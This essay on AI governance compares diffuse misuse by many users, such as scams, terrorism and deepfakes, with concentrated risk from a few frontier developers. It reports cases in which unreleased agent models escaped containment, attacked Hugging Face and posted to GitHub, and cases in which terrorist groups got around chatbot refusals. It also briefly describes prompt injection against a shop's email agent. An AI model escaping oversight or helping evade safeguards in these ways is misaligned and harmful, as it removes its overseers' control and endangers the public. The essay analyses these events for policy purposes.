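# Governing AI misuse by many people and AI risk from a few developers

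## Who can cause harm with AI, and who can prevent it

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules and technical controls people use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. One source of danger is diffuse misuse, the harmful use of AI by many separate people or small groups, each hard to identify in advance. The other is concentrated developer risk, the danger from the conduct, failures or power of the few organisations that build the strongest models.

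AI has far more users than developers. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest public models of late 2026, known as frontier models. The best models that anyone may download, most of them Chinese, are some months behind.

### Two cases

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints from the public with some link to AI, with reported losses of nearly $893 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives these figures alongside the year's totals of over a million complaints and $21 billion in losses. AI-linked complaints were therefore about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses. Both shares are uncertain, because victims who never suspected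 that a chatbot wrote the messages would not mention AI, and some of those who do mention it may be wrong.

A complaint rarely reveals who ran the scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one group of scammers, very likely based in Cambodia and probably in or near the city of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages to their targets, invent dating profiles and investment experts, forge images of passports and legal notices, and pose as police officers collecting fines. They also used it for staff announcements and records of what workers owed. Some conversations touched on detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing may have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities. Based on the scammers' own messages, it thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets.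 That is a small part of a problem that brings one country's police more than 22,000 complaints a year. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had already described other networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The Cambodian police could raid a compound in Poipet if they found it and wanted to. An American court would struggle to reach the operators, and OpenAI's account of the scam names none of them. A government could more easily order OpenAI to look for ChatGPT accounts used in such scams and close them, but that would stop the scammers only for as long as they depended on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people the company catches typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some use several companies' models for different parts of the job.

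The other case took place inside a single company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced so that the tests would show their full ability. The models ran as agents, meaning they used software tools and pursued a task without step-by-step instructions. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

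In this case the government could easily identify whom to act against, and in November 2026 California sued two OpenAI entities by name. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General asks a court to impose penalties and order the company to change its conduct. The state's lawyers allege that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. They also allege a longer run of failures, with more than 80 escapes from containment by the count in Katz (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The complaint rests on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate AI. Still, a single firm could halt the activity, whereas no one can halt fraud in this way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*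 (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks.

However, having an identifiable company to take to court does not solve everything. According to California, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. An order to stop an attack is of little use until somebody notices the attack, so what each party can detect matters as well as what it controls.

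### From chips to users

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the parties that may be involved in an AI harm such as fraud into seven groups: chip companies, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, the platforms people use to buy things and reach one another, and end users.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. NVIDIA holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. This makes chip production a chokepoint, a necessary step that few parties control. Since 2022 the United States has used it to restrict which chips foreign buyers may have. The chip companies know who bought their products, but they cannot tell whether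 a chip is running a climate model or a phishing campaign.

Most developers rent their computing from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies bill by use, so they already measure how many processor-hours and how much energy each customer consumes. They can notice a very large training run and cut the customer off at once. But inspecting the content of a run closely would reveal the customer's training methods, which developers guard as trade secrets.

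Data suppliers, such as firms that collect web pages or label examples, know what goes into a model. The primer finds that regulating them helps most against privacy violations, copyright infringement and bias, so such rules matter less for the two risks here.

The developer then trains the model, a long process of adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Before release, only the developer knows what the model can do and how it behaves in tests, as was the case at OpenAI in July. Outsiders learn some of this where the law requires disclosure. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

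A model's weights have to run on somebody's computer to answer a question. OpenAI calls a company that hosts and runs models an inference provider. Every request and reply passes through the provider's machines, so it can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. A deployer builds a product on the model, such as a hiring tool or a companion chatbot, and has more context than the inference provider. The deployer of a medical chatbot knows that a person asking about doses is probably a patient, while the inference provider might see only the text.

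Messaging services, online shops and sites for hiring casual labour are outside the AI industry, but a scammer needs some way to reach the victim, and a poisoner needs chemicals. *Mapping AI Policy* therefore treats these platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. They see the message or the purchase, though they often cannot tell whether AI was involved. They can still be the first to notice something wrong. For example, OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp.

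The user is at the end of the chain and may be the only person who knows what a request is for. For example, a scammer and a man with a girlfriend abroad can each ask an AI to translate the same affectionate message. Courts can punish the scammer afterwards if he is caught.

One company can occupy several of these positions. Google sells cloud computing, draws data from YouTube, trains models and serves them to the public. OpenAI was involved in the Poipet scams as the host of the scammers' chatbot, and in the Hugging Face break-in as a developer. Controls near the chip end of the supply chain generally involve few parties, but they can't separate harmful uses from harmless ones because nobody there knows what the computing is for. Rules nearer the user can single out a harmful use and leave others alone, but somebody has to monitor an enormous number of uses.

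### Hosted and open-weight models

How much of this chain a provider can monitor depends on what the developer does with the weights. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines and users reach it only through a service, so the provider can log their requests, refuse to answer, or cut off their access. If the provider discovers a dangerous flaw, it can change the model for everyone the same day.

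The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. When someone runs the model on private hardware, the developer has no record of the use and no account to suspend. The user can also train the model further, which may remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

The two categories overlap in practice. Many people use open-weight models through an inference provider, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own. The provider sees their requests, just as OpenAI sees requests to ChatGPT. But if one provider refuses to serve them, they can switch to another that hosts the same model, or rent servers and run it themselves. If they rent servers, the cloud company sees little more than how much computing power they use.

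During the July attack, Hugging Face's security team tried to use AI against the intruding agents, but the first model's guardrails around cyberattack work got in the way. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reported. The guardrails hindered the defenders as they would have hindered an attacker, who could also have switched to an open model. This is one episode, and the account comes from Hugging Face, whose business rests on openly shared models.

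### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Harms from AI also differ in whether anyone intended them. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a working model to do harm, as the scammers in Poipet did. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a chatbot invents a plausible medical claim and a patient relies on it, or a hiring tool systematically rejects qualified people. In a loss of control, a model acts outside the limits its operators set, and they fail, at least for a time, to notice or stop it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate risk category. The Hugging Face attack is the obvious example. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports a separate, smaller incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

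The line between accident and loss of control is open to dispute, as OpenAI's and California's accounts of the attack show. OpenAI focuses on agents that circumvented its controls. The California Attorney General dismisses the talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to test models known to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Both accounts can be true, since a model can behave in ways its developers never asked for and they can also be careless about where they let it do so. But OpenAI's account draws attention to how developers train models, while the Attorney General's draws attention to how they run their laboratories.

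These three kinds of harm only partly match the two risks, because users and developers can each cause more than one kind. The diffuse risk is defined as misuse, but a billion users can also have many accidents. Concentrated developer risk includes accidents and loss of control inside a laboratory, as well as deliberate abuse if a developer uses its own models against other people.

Intent does affect who ought to answer for a harm. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has a principle that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* applies this principle to AI. For unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, liability would fall on developers and deployers, who can build in protections. For deliberate misuse, it may fall on the user, who chose to do it. But a court can act only against someone it can identify and reach,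 and the primer acknowledges that many misusers are anonymous or abroad. In those cases it sees more value in chokepoints such as chips and cloud computing. With diffuse misuse, then, the person most to blame and the company a court can reach are often different parties, though in the July case they were the same.

### The main tools

Licensing forbids an activity, such as a training run above a certain size, until an authority permits it. Inspection lets outsiders, such as a government body like the UK's AI Security Institute, test a developer's models and check its safeguards. Monitoring means watching how people use a model for signs of harm. Access control limits a capability to certain users. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security workers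 more capable models in tiers. Liability makes a party pay for harm that it caused or should have prevented. Protective measures in society make the targets harder to hurt. Examples include better ventilation against an engineered disease and the defensive AI that OpenAI wants governments to provide to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities.

These tools take effect at different times. Licences and access rules apply before any harm occurs, which matters most when the damage would be irreversible, but someone has to predict the harm, and a bad prediction blocks useful work. Liability applies after the harm, so it can fit the facts of the case, but the victim has already been harmed and must find someone to sue. Good ventilation protects people from a germ even if nobody ever learns who released it.

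## What makes misuse diffuse

A romance scam and a deliberately started epidemic can both be diffuse misuse, since both can come from people nobody was watching. A safeguard that stops half of all attempts is a success against scams but may not be against epidemics. Most of the difference comes from three properties of an act, which vary separately: how many people could do it, how much harm it does each time, and how visible it is beforehand.

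### Number, harm and visibility

How diffuse misuse is depends on how many people or groups are able to carry it out, whether or not they want to. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) counts only those who have the "full stack", meaning that they can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver it. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but by this test only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons.

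AI can raise the number of people able to do harm by supplying a step they were missing. How much it does so for the worst acts is disputed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attack with a germ also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a myth that amateur biology offers terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need, but it predates chatbots, which may now supply some of the knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers have an advantage over ordinary adopters of AI, because they can use a new model right away, while a company has to change its procedures before the model is much use to it.

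Harm per act ranges from one emptied bank account to millions of deaths. Visibility is the hardest of the three properties to assess because it depends on who is looking. A DNA supplier might notice a strange order that the police would never hear about. A scammer's requests to a chatbot look much like anyone else's, and software designed to tell them apart makes mistakes. When someone makes a sexual deepfake (a fake sexual image of a real person) with a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be nothing for others to see until the image circulates.

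Misuse is diffuse when many people can commit it and few of them are visible beforehand. Large numbers alone don't make an act hard to govern. Millions of people can drive too fast, but cameras can record their speed and number plates, and governments manage speeding tolerably well. A nuclear arsenal could do enormous harm, but few can build one and the plants are hard to hide. When misuse is diffuse, the harm each act does determines how much failure a society can tolerate.

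### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

Reported losses in the AI-linked complaints the FBI received in 2025 averaged about $40,000 per complaint. A loss of that size or a sexual deepfake can ruin a victim, but neither threatens a whole society. Suppose a million people each have a one in a thousand chance of committing a $10,000 fraud this year. The expected result is 1,000 frauds and $10 million in losses. A measure that keeps half of those people away from the necessary tools would save $5 million. The authorities could then count the remaining frauds, see which methods still worked and try again next year. A measure against this kind of misuse succeeds if it lowers the rate of harm while keeping the burden on everyone else acceptable.

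This standard fails when one act could cause a catastrophe. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that there are enough bad actors to assume that some will attempt attacks, and that a single success could cause thousands or millions of deaths. The aim then has to be a low probability that any attack succeeds. It is also much harder to tell whether a policy is working. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, there is about a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one, and a government could easily take those ten years as proof that its safeguards worked.

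The two standards justify blocking different amounts of harmless work. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recommends targeted measures where they suffice, because blunt limits on what a model can do also block harmless uses. For example, a model that cannot produce violent content cannot help with a novel that contains violence. That loss outweighs the benefit of preventing some unpleasant text, but GovAI accepts that even fairly blunt limits may be justified where the possible harm is severe.

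### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known treatment of the catastrophic case. Bostrom imagines that physics had worked differently, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one.

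Szilard might try to keep this secret, but other physicists would discover it, and he could not explain why they should stay silent without revealing it. A government might close physics departments, but that would make clever people wonder what the secret was. After the first few explosions it might confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty of both would remain in drawers and rubbish tips. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

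Bostrom calls a technology a type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, by default, it is extremely likely to devastate civilisation. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default is a world much like the present one, where the police can't reliably stop small groups before they act, states often fail to solve global problems together, and people have very varied motives. A few of those people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

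Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a type-1 vulnerability. A germ that the same team could make and that killed billions after a single release would count. So would a hydrogen bomb that anyone could build at home. One person could not destroy civilisation with it, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities is difficult, but hundreds of separate people would probably each destroy a city.

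Bostrom's other types do not require unusual motives. In type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as striking first in a nuclear crisis. In type-2b, a great many people have ordinary reasons to do slightly damaging things that add up, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Type-0 is a technology with a hidden danger that its users discover too late. The contrast between types 1 and 2a matters most here. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear strike is not very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. If that ability spreads widely enough, the same rare motive becomes a serious danger.

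The thought experiment shows that such a technology is conceivable, but it doesn't show that AI will provide one. Bostrom himself treats the wider hypothesis as an open question. His remedy for a type-1 vulnerability, far more intensive preventive policing, has its own dangers.

### The probability that somebody does it

A short calculation shows why a rare motive can matter so much. Let p be the chance that one person who is able to carry out a catastrophic act does so within a year, and let N be the number of such people. Each of them refrains with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

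P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million and N at one million, P is 63 per cent. The table gives some other combinations.

| Number of actors (N) | Chance for each (p) | Chance of at least one act (P) | P after halving p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people | 1 in a million | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 million people | 1 in a million | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 people | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.5% |
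| 5 developers | 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 developers | 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.00025% |

Halving the number of people has the same effect as halving p, so a rule that took the capability away from half of the million would still leave a 39 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, the rule would have to exclude 99 people in 100. With five developers that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, halving the risk at each firm cuts the total risk from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent.

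When p is small, P depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, the expected number of acts. A million people with a chance of one in 20 million each would also produce 4.9 per cent, and halving their risk would reduce that to 2.5 per cent. Halving the risk works poorly in the 63 per cent case because the expected number of acts starts at one a year. It still prevents half of the expected acts, which matters a great deal if a society could survive the first one.

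The practical difference between the two groups is how hard it is to change p or N. A regulator can identify five developers and inspect each one. It is much harder to change the behaviour of a million unknown people, or to keep the capability from 990,000 of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that government oversight of ever-smaller AI developers would be both difficult and undesirable, and this concern applies even more strongly to oversight of users.

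Nobody has measured p. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the same formula to work out how long civilisation would last if some number of molecular biologists knew how to end it. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, civilisation's median lifespan would be 231 years with 3,000 such people and 23 years with 30,000. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low. But Swiss life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* mostly rated the risk of misuse as very low, and some pointed out that biologists had had powerful tools for years with only one large-scale misuse of research, the American anthrax letters of 2001. This is some comfort, but it doesn't show whether very few biologists want to cause mass death or very few are able to. If the reason is that few are able to, a technology that makes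 the act easier would remove that protection.

The formula also assumes that everybody has the same p, which is false. Sotos handles modest differences by treating one person with triple the risk as three people. Extreme differences matter more. Suppose 999,999 people out of a million would never do it and one certainly would. The average chance is still one in a million, but P is now 100 per cent. Excluding half of the people at random would cut P to 50 per cent, while excluding that one person would cut it to zero. So the figure of 99 people in 100 applies to a rule that excludes people at random. Vetting can do much better if dangerous people look different from the rest, which depends on how visible their intentions are.

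The other large assumption is independence. If all million people acted or refrained together, P would be one in a million. Real people are neither fully independent nor perfectly coordinated. They read the same news and may copy one another, and Bostrom expects that a first nuclear attack of the "easy" kind would give many people the idea. Such copying makes attacks cluster, so others might follow the first. Developers are not independent either, since they use similar methods and feel the same commercial pressure. If the five firms' failures always coincided, the yearly chance of at least one failure would fall from 4.9 to 1 per cent, but any failure would involve all five firms.

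Bostrom is more pessimistic, estimating that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take one malicious person, or ten, or a thousand, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the group helps only if the number needed lies between its old size and its new one. If far more people are willing to act than the disaster requires, removing half of them changes little. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes a difference in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. The reasoning is sound, but the estimate depends on that spread, which is a guess.

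### Why punishment and lawsuits lose their force

Punishment and lawsuits come after the harm, so they can prevent it only by changing what people expect to pay. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes someone who spends an amount x on precautions, which reduce the probability p(x) of causing a harm of size h. Society would like that person to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. But the person has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q. The cost the person actually faces is

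x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If a person who owns $20,000 causes $1 million in harm and one victim in ten sues, the person's expected liability is only $2,000. Shavell proves that people in this position take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, give the usual names for the two causes: the "judgment proof" problem, when injurers cannot pay, and the "disappearing defendant" problem, when they never come to court. Shavell's model concerns accidents. Incentives are presumably worse in fraud, because a fraudster profits from the harm.

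Prison is meant to fill this gap, because a person with no money can still lose their freedom. It can deter fraudsters, who mostly want money, if they expect to be caught. It does little to deter someone who is ready to die. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because some people would go ahead anyway and the punishment would come after the damage.

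Borders further reduce the chance of a penalty, as in the Poipet case. Governments can cooperate only if they agree on what to pursue and have the capacity to pursue it. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue consider whether their countries could coordinate against such misuse, and whether that would be enough without help for other countries.

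Many harms also come to light too late, or in pieces too small for anyone to pursue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) mentions health and environmental damage that victims can't trace to its source, or that falls on so many people that nobody sues. It lists the chance of escaping suit, the chance of being unable to pay, and administrative costs among the factors that decide between lawsuits and safety rules. Fraud can go unpursued in the same way. Someone who loses $200 to a fake shop won't hire a lawyer, and the police may not open a file. Only a body that collects thousands of complaints can see that one group took all the money, and by then the group may have moved on.

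When people are unlikely to pay for the harm they cause, Shavell's model favours rules that set a standard of care in advance. But it assumes that everyone must meet the standard before starting the activity. A government can enforce that requirement on a factory or a company with a large data centre. A scammer using a downloaded AI model will not apply for permission, and people who stay hidden can escape the rule as well as lawsuits.

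One way around this is to sue the developer, which is easier to find and has more money. Courts are wary of such claims, with some reason. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steals from a digital wallet. If developers were liable for every misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft even if it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan instead favours liability for negligence, under which developers pay only if they failed to take such care. That leaves many victims of ordinary misuse without compensation from anyone.

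In a catastrophe, the developer too may be unable to pay. Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and concludes that no AI firm could cover damage on that scale. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer with assets below $1 trillion that must choose between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, more profitable, carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the firm under strict liability, which applies however careful the firm was, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason, because a careful firm might escape liability, but neither rule would raise enough money to compensate the victims.

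### A gang, a state and a careless user

A criminal gang such as the one in Poipet fits the definition. There are many gangs, each does moderate harm by the standards of a whole society, and outsiders can rarely identify one before it starts. But a gang of 200 people under one boss should count as one actor in the formula, because the members do not decide independently. It is easier to find than 200 individuals working alone because it needs premises, recruits workers and moves money, and a single raid can stop all its scams. If a few gangs committed most AI-assisted fraud, ordinary police work could achieve more than the number of complaints suggests.

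A state hacking unit that uses a public chatbot to write deceptive emails is harder to classify. The company that runs the chatbot faces much the same problem as with a scammer, since the account can look like any other. Other governments face a different problem, because states are few, have lasting interests, and can face sanctions or retaliation if investigators trace the attack to them. A state can also build or buy what the chatbot provided, so closing the account may achieve little. Although this misuse is hard to see beforehand and the same monitoring may catch both kinds, it is not diffuse misuse, because it comes from one of a limited number of powerful organisations.

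The owner of a small shop might let an AI agent handle email and payments. If someone sends the agent a message with hidden instructions (prompt injection), the agent may follow them and cause a loss to a third party. The sender has committed misuse, but the owner's part in it is an accident, perhaps a careless one. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear such risks when they could not have foreseen the error.

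Careless users are at least as numerous as malicious ones, probably far more so, and just as hard to identify in advance. But the law can influence them more easily. The shop owner isn't hiding, may have insurance, and would welcome a warning or a safer default setting. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers three responses to harm by AI agents: ordinary lawsuits, immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. Such a fund would suit the shop's case well, since the sender, the owner and the developer share the blame. It could also compensate the victims of scammers, but it wouldn't discourage the scammers.

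Whether someone is malicious or careless matters less as the possible harm grows. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, before anyone can build a safe version. One careless person could then cause the harm. Sotos's formula includes this possibility because its yearly probability covers ineptitude and bad design as well as hatred and greed.

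## What is known about misuse by individuals and small groups

### Recorded cases

Victims often report fraud, so it is better documented than most kinds of misuse. The AI-linked complaints the FBI received in 2025 show that the problem is large, but not how much of it AI caused. Romance scams existed before chatbots, and a gang that uses a chatbot to translate its messages might otherwise have hired translators. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing similar gangs that do and don't use it.

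Companies' threat reports fill in some of what complaints leave out. OpenAI could read the Poipet scammers' conversations, so it could describe their methods, and even their staff records, in more detail than any victim could. But these reports are a poor basis for estimating how many people misuse AI, because a company can report only the misuse it finds on its own service. A company that bans 100 scammers in a year may have had 200 on its service, if it caught half of them, or 10,000, if it caught one in 100. If it bans 200 the next year, there may have been twice as many scammers, or it may have become better at detecting them.

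These reports never include misuse on private hardware. Even when a home-made sexual deepfake is discovered, the police may not be able to tell which model produced it.

Terrorist plots come to light mostly through criminal investigations. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In late August 2026, for example, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it. The count leaves out undiscovered plots and may include some in which the chatbot added nothing to what a search engine would have provided.

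Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge, has gathered the fullest evidence from inside a terrorist organisation, through 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said the movement's two main factions both used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, and plan and review attacks. One former fighter said the group once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an operation, and had since learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough.

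Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists trained selected Boko Haram commanders in person to use AI, and one session had 30 to 50 participants. Both factions set up units to question the chatbots, manage paid accounts and pass answers up the chain of command. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members tried to get around it or asked their foreign contacts for help. If a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

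*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) relies on the recollections of people who left Boko Haram. Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's abilities, or that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, so they provide little evidence about the safeguards on the newest models. Boko Haram is also an awkward example of diffuse misuse because it is neither small nor unknown to the authorities, though its accounts may still have looked ordinary to the companies that ran the chatbots.

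Others have tested safeguards directly. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and judged that 32 per cent received usable information, the German broadcaster DW reported. Both tests show that models often give answers they are supposed to withhold, but they don't measure how much those answers would help somebody who already has a search engine.

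### Trials with beginners

Researchers call that extra help uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the other tools available to them. They measure it by giving AI to some people and only the ordinary internet to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a working laboratory, with 153 people randomly divided into two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked alone over eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

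Both groups could search the web and watch videos. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce that difference. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them.

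The AI group made somewhat more partial progress. In growing human cells, the easiest of the three central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the chance of success, but it more probably raised it somewhat, and it is unlikely to have tripled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

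The benefit may have been small because the models made mistakes that a beginner could miss. In the chat logs, they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands.

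AI helped far more when the whole task was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners eight sets of biology problems, some of which could take up to 13 hours. With AI, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the beginners using AI did better than they did on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain part of the gap. The study was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI and a few found some of the questions posted online.

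The models in both studies were from roughly the same period, so their age cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that AI can often complete a task on a computer by itself, whereas in a laboratory a person still has to carry out the instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat beginners who had their help, so some beginners would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. Nearly 90 per cent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

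In a third group of studies, people plan an attack without carrying out any of it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran an early one with 15 teams and models from summer 2023, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study at Amazon, which tested a model before release. For most of the CBRN categories (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

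One of Amazon's groups planned with the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In some cases they rated the plans made with AI as equal to an expert's instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over ordinary search only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A model can therefore give expert-quality instructions and still help little, if a determined person could have found most of the information elsewhere.

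The choice of comparison can also hide an increase in risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the American developer's new model, Beam, helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with one already available is a sensible way to judge what a single release adds. But if each of ten successive releases made attackers 10 per cent more capable than the one before, every developer could report a small increase, and attackers would end up 2.6 times as capable as they were at the start.

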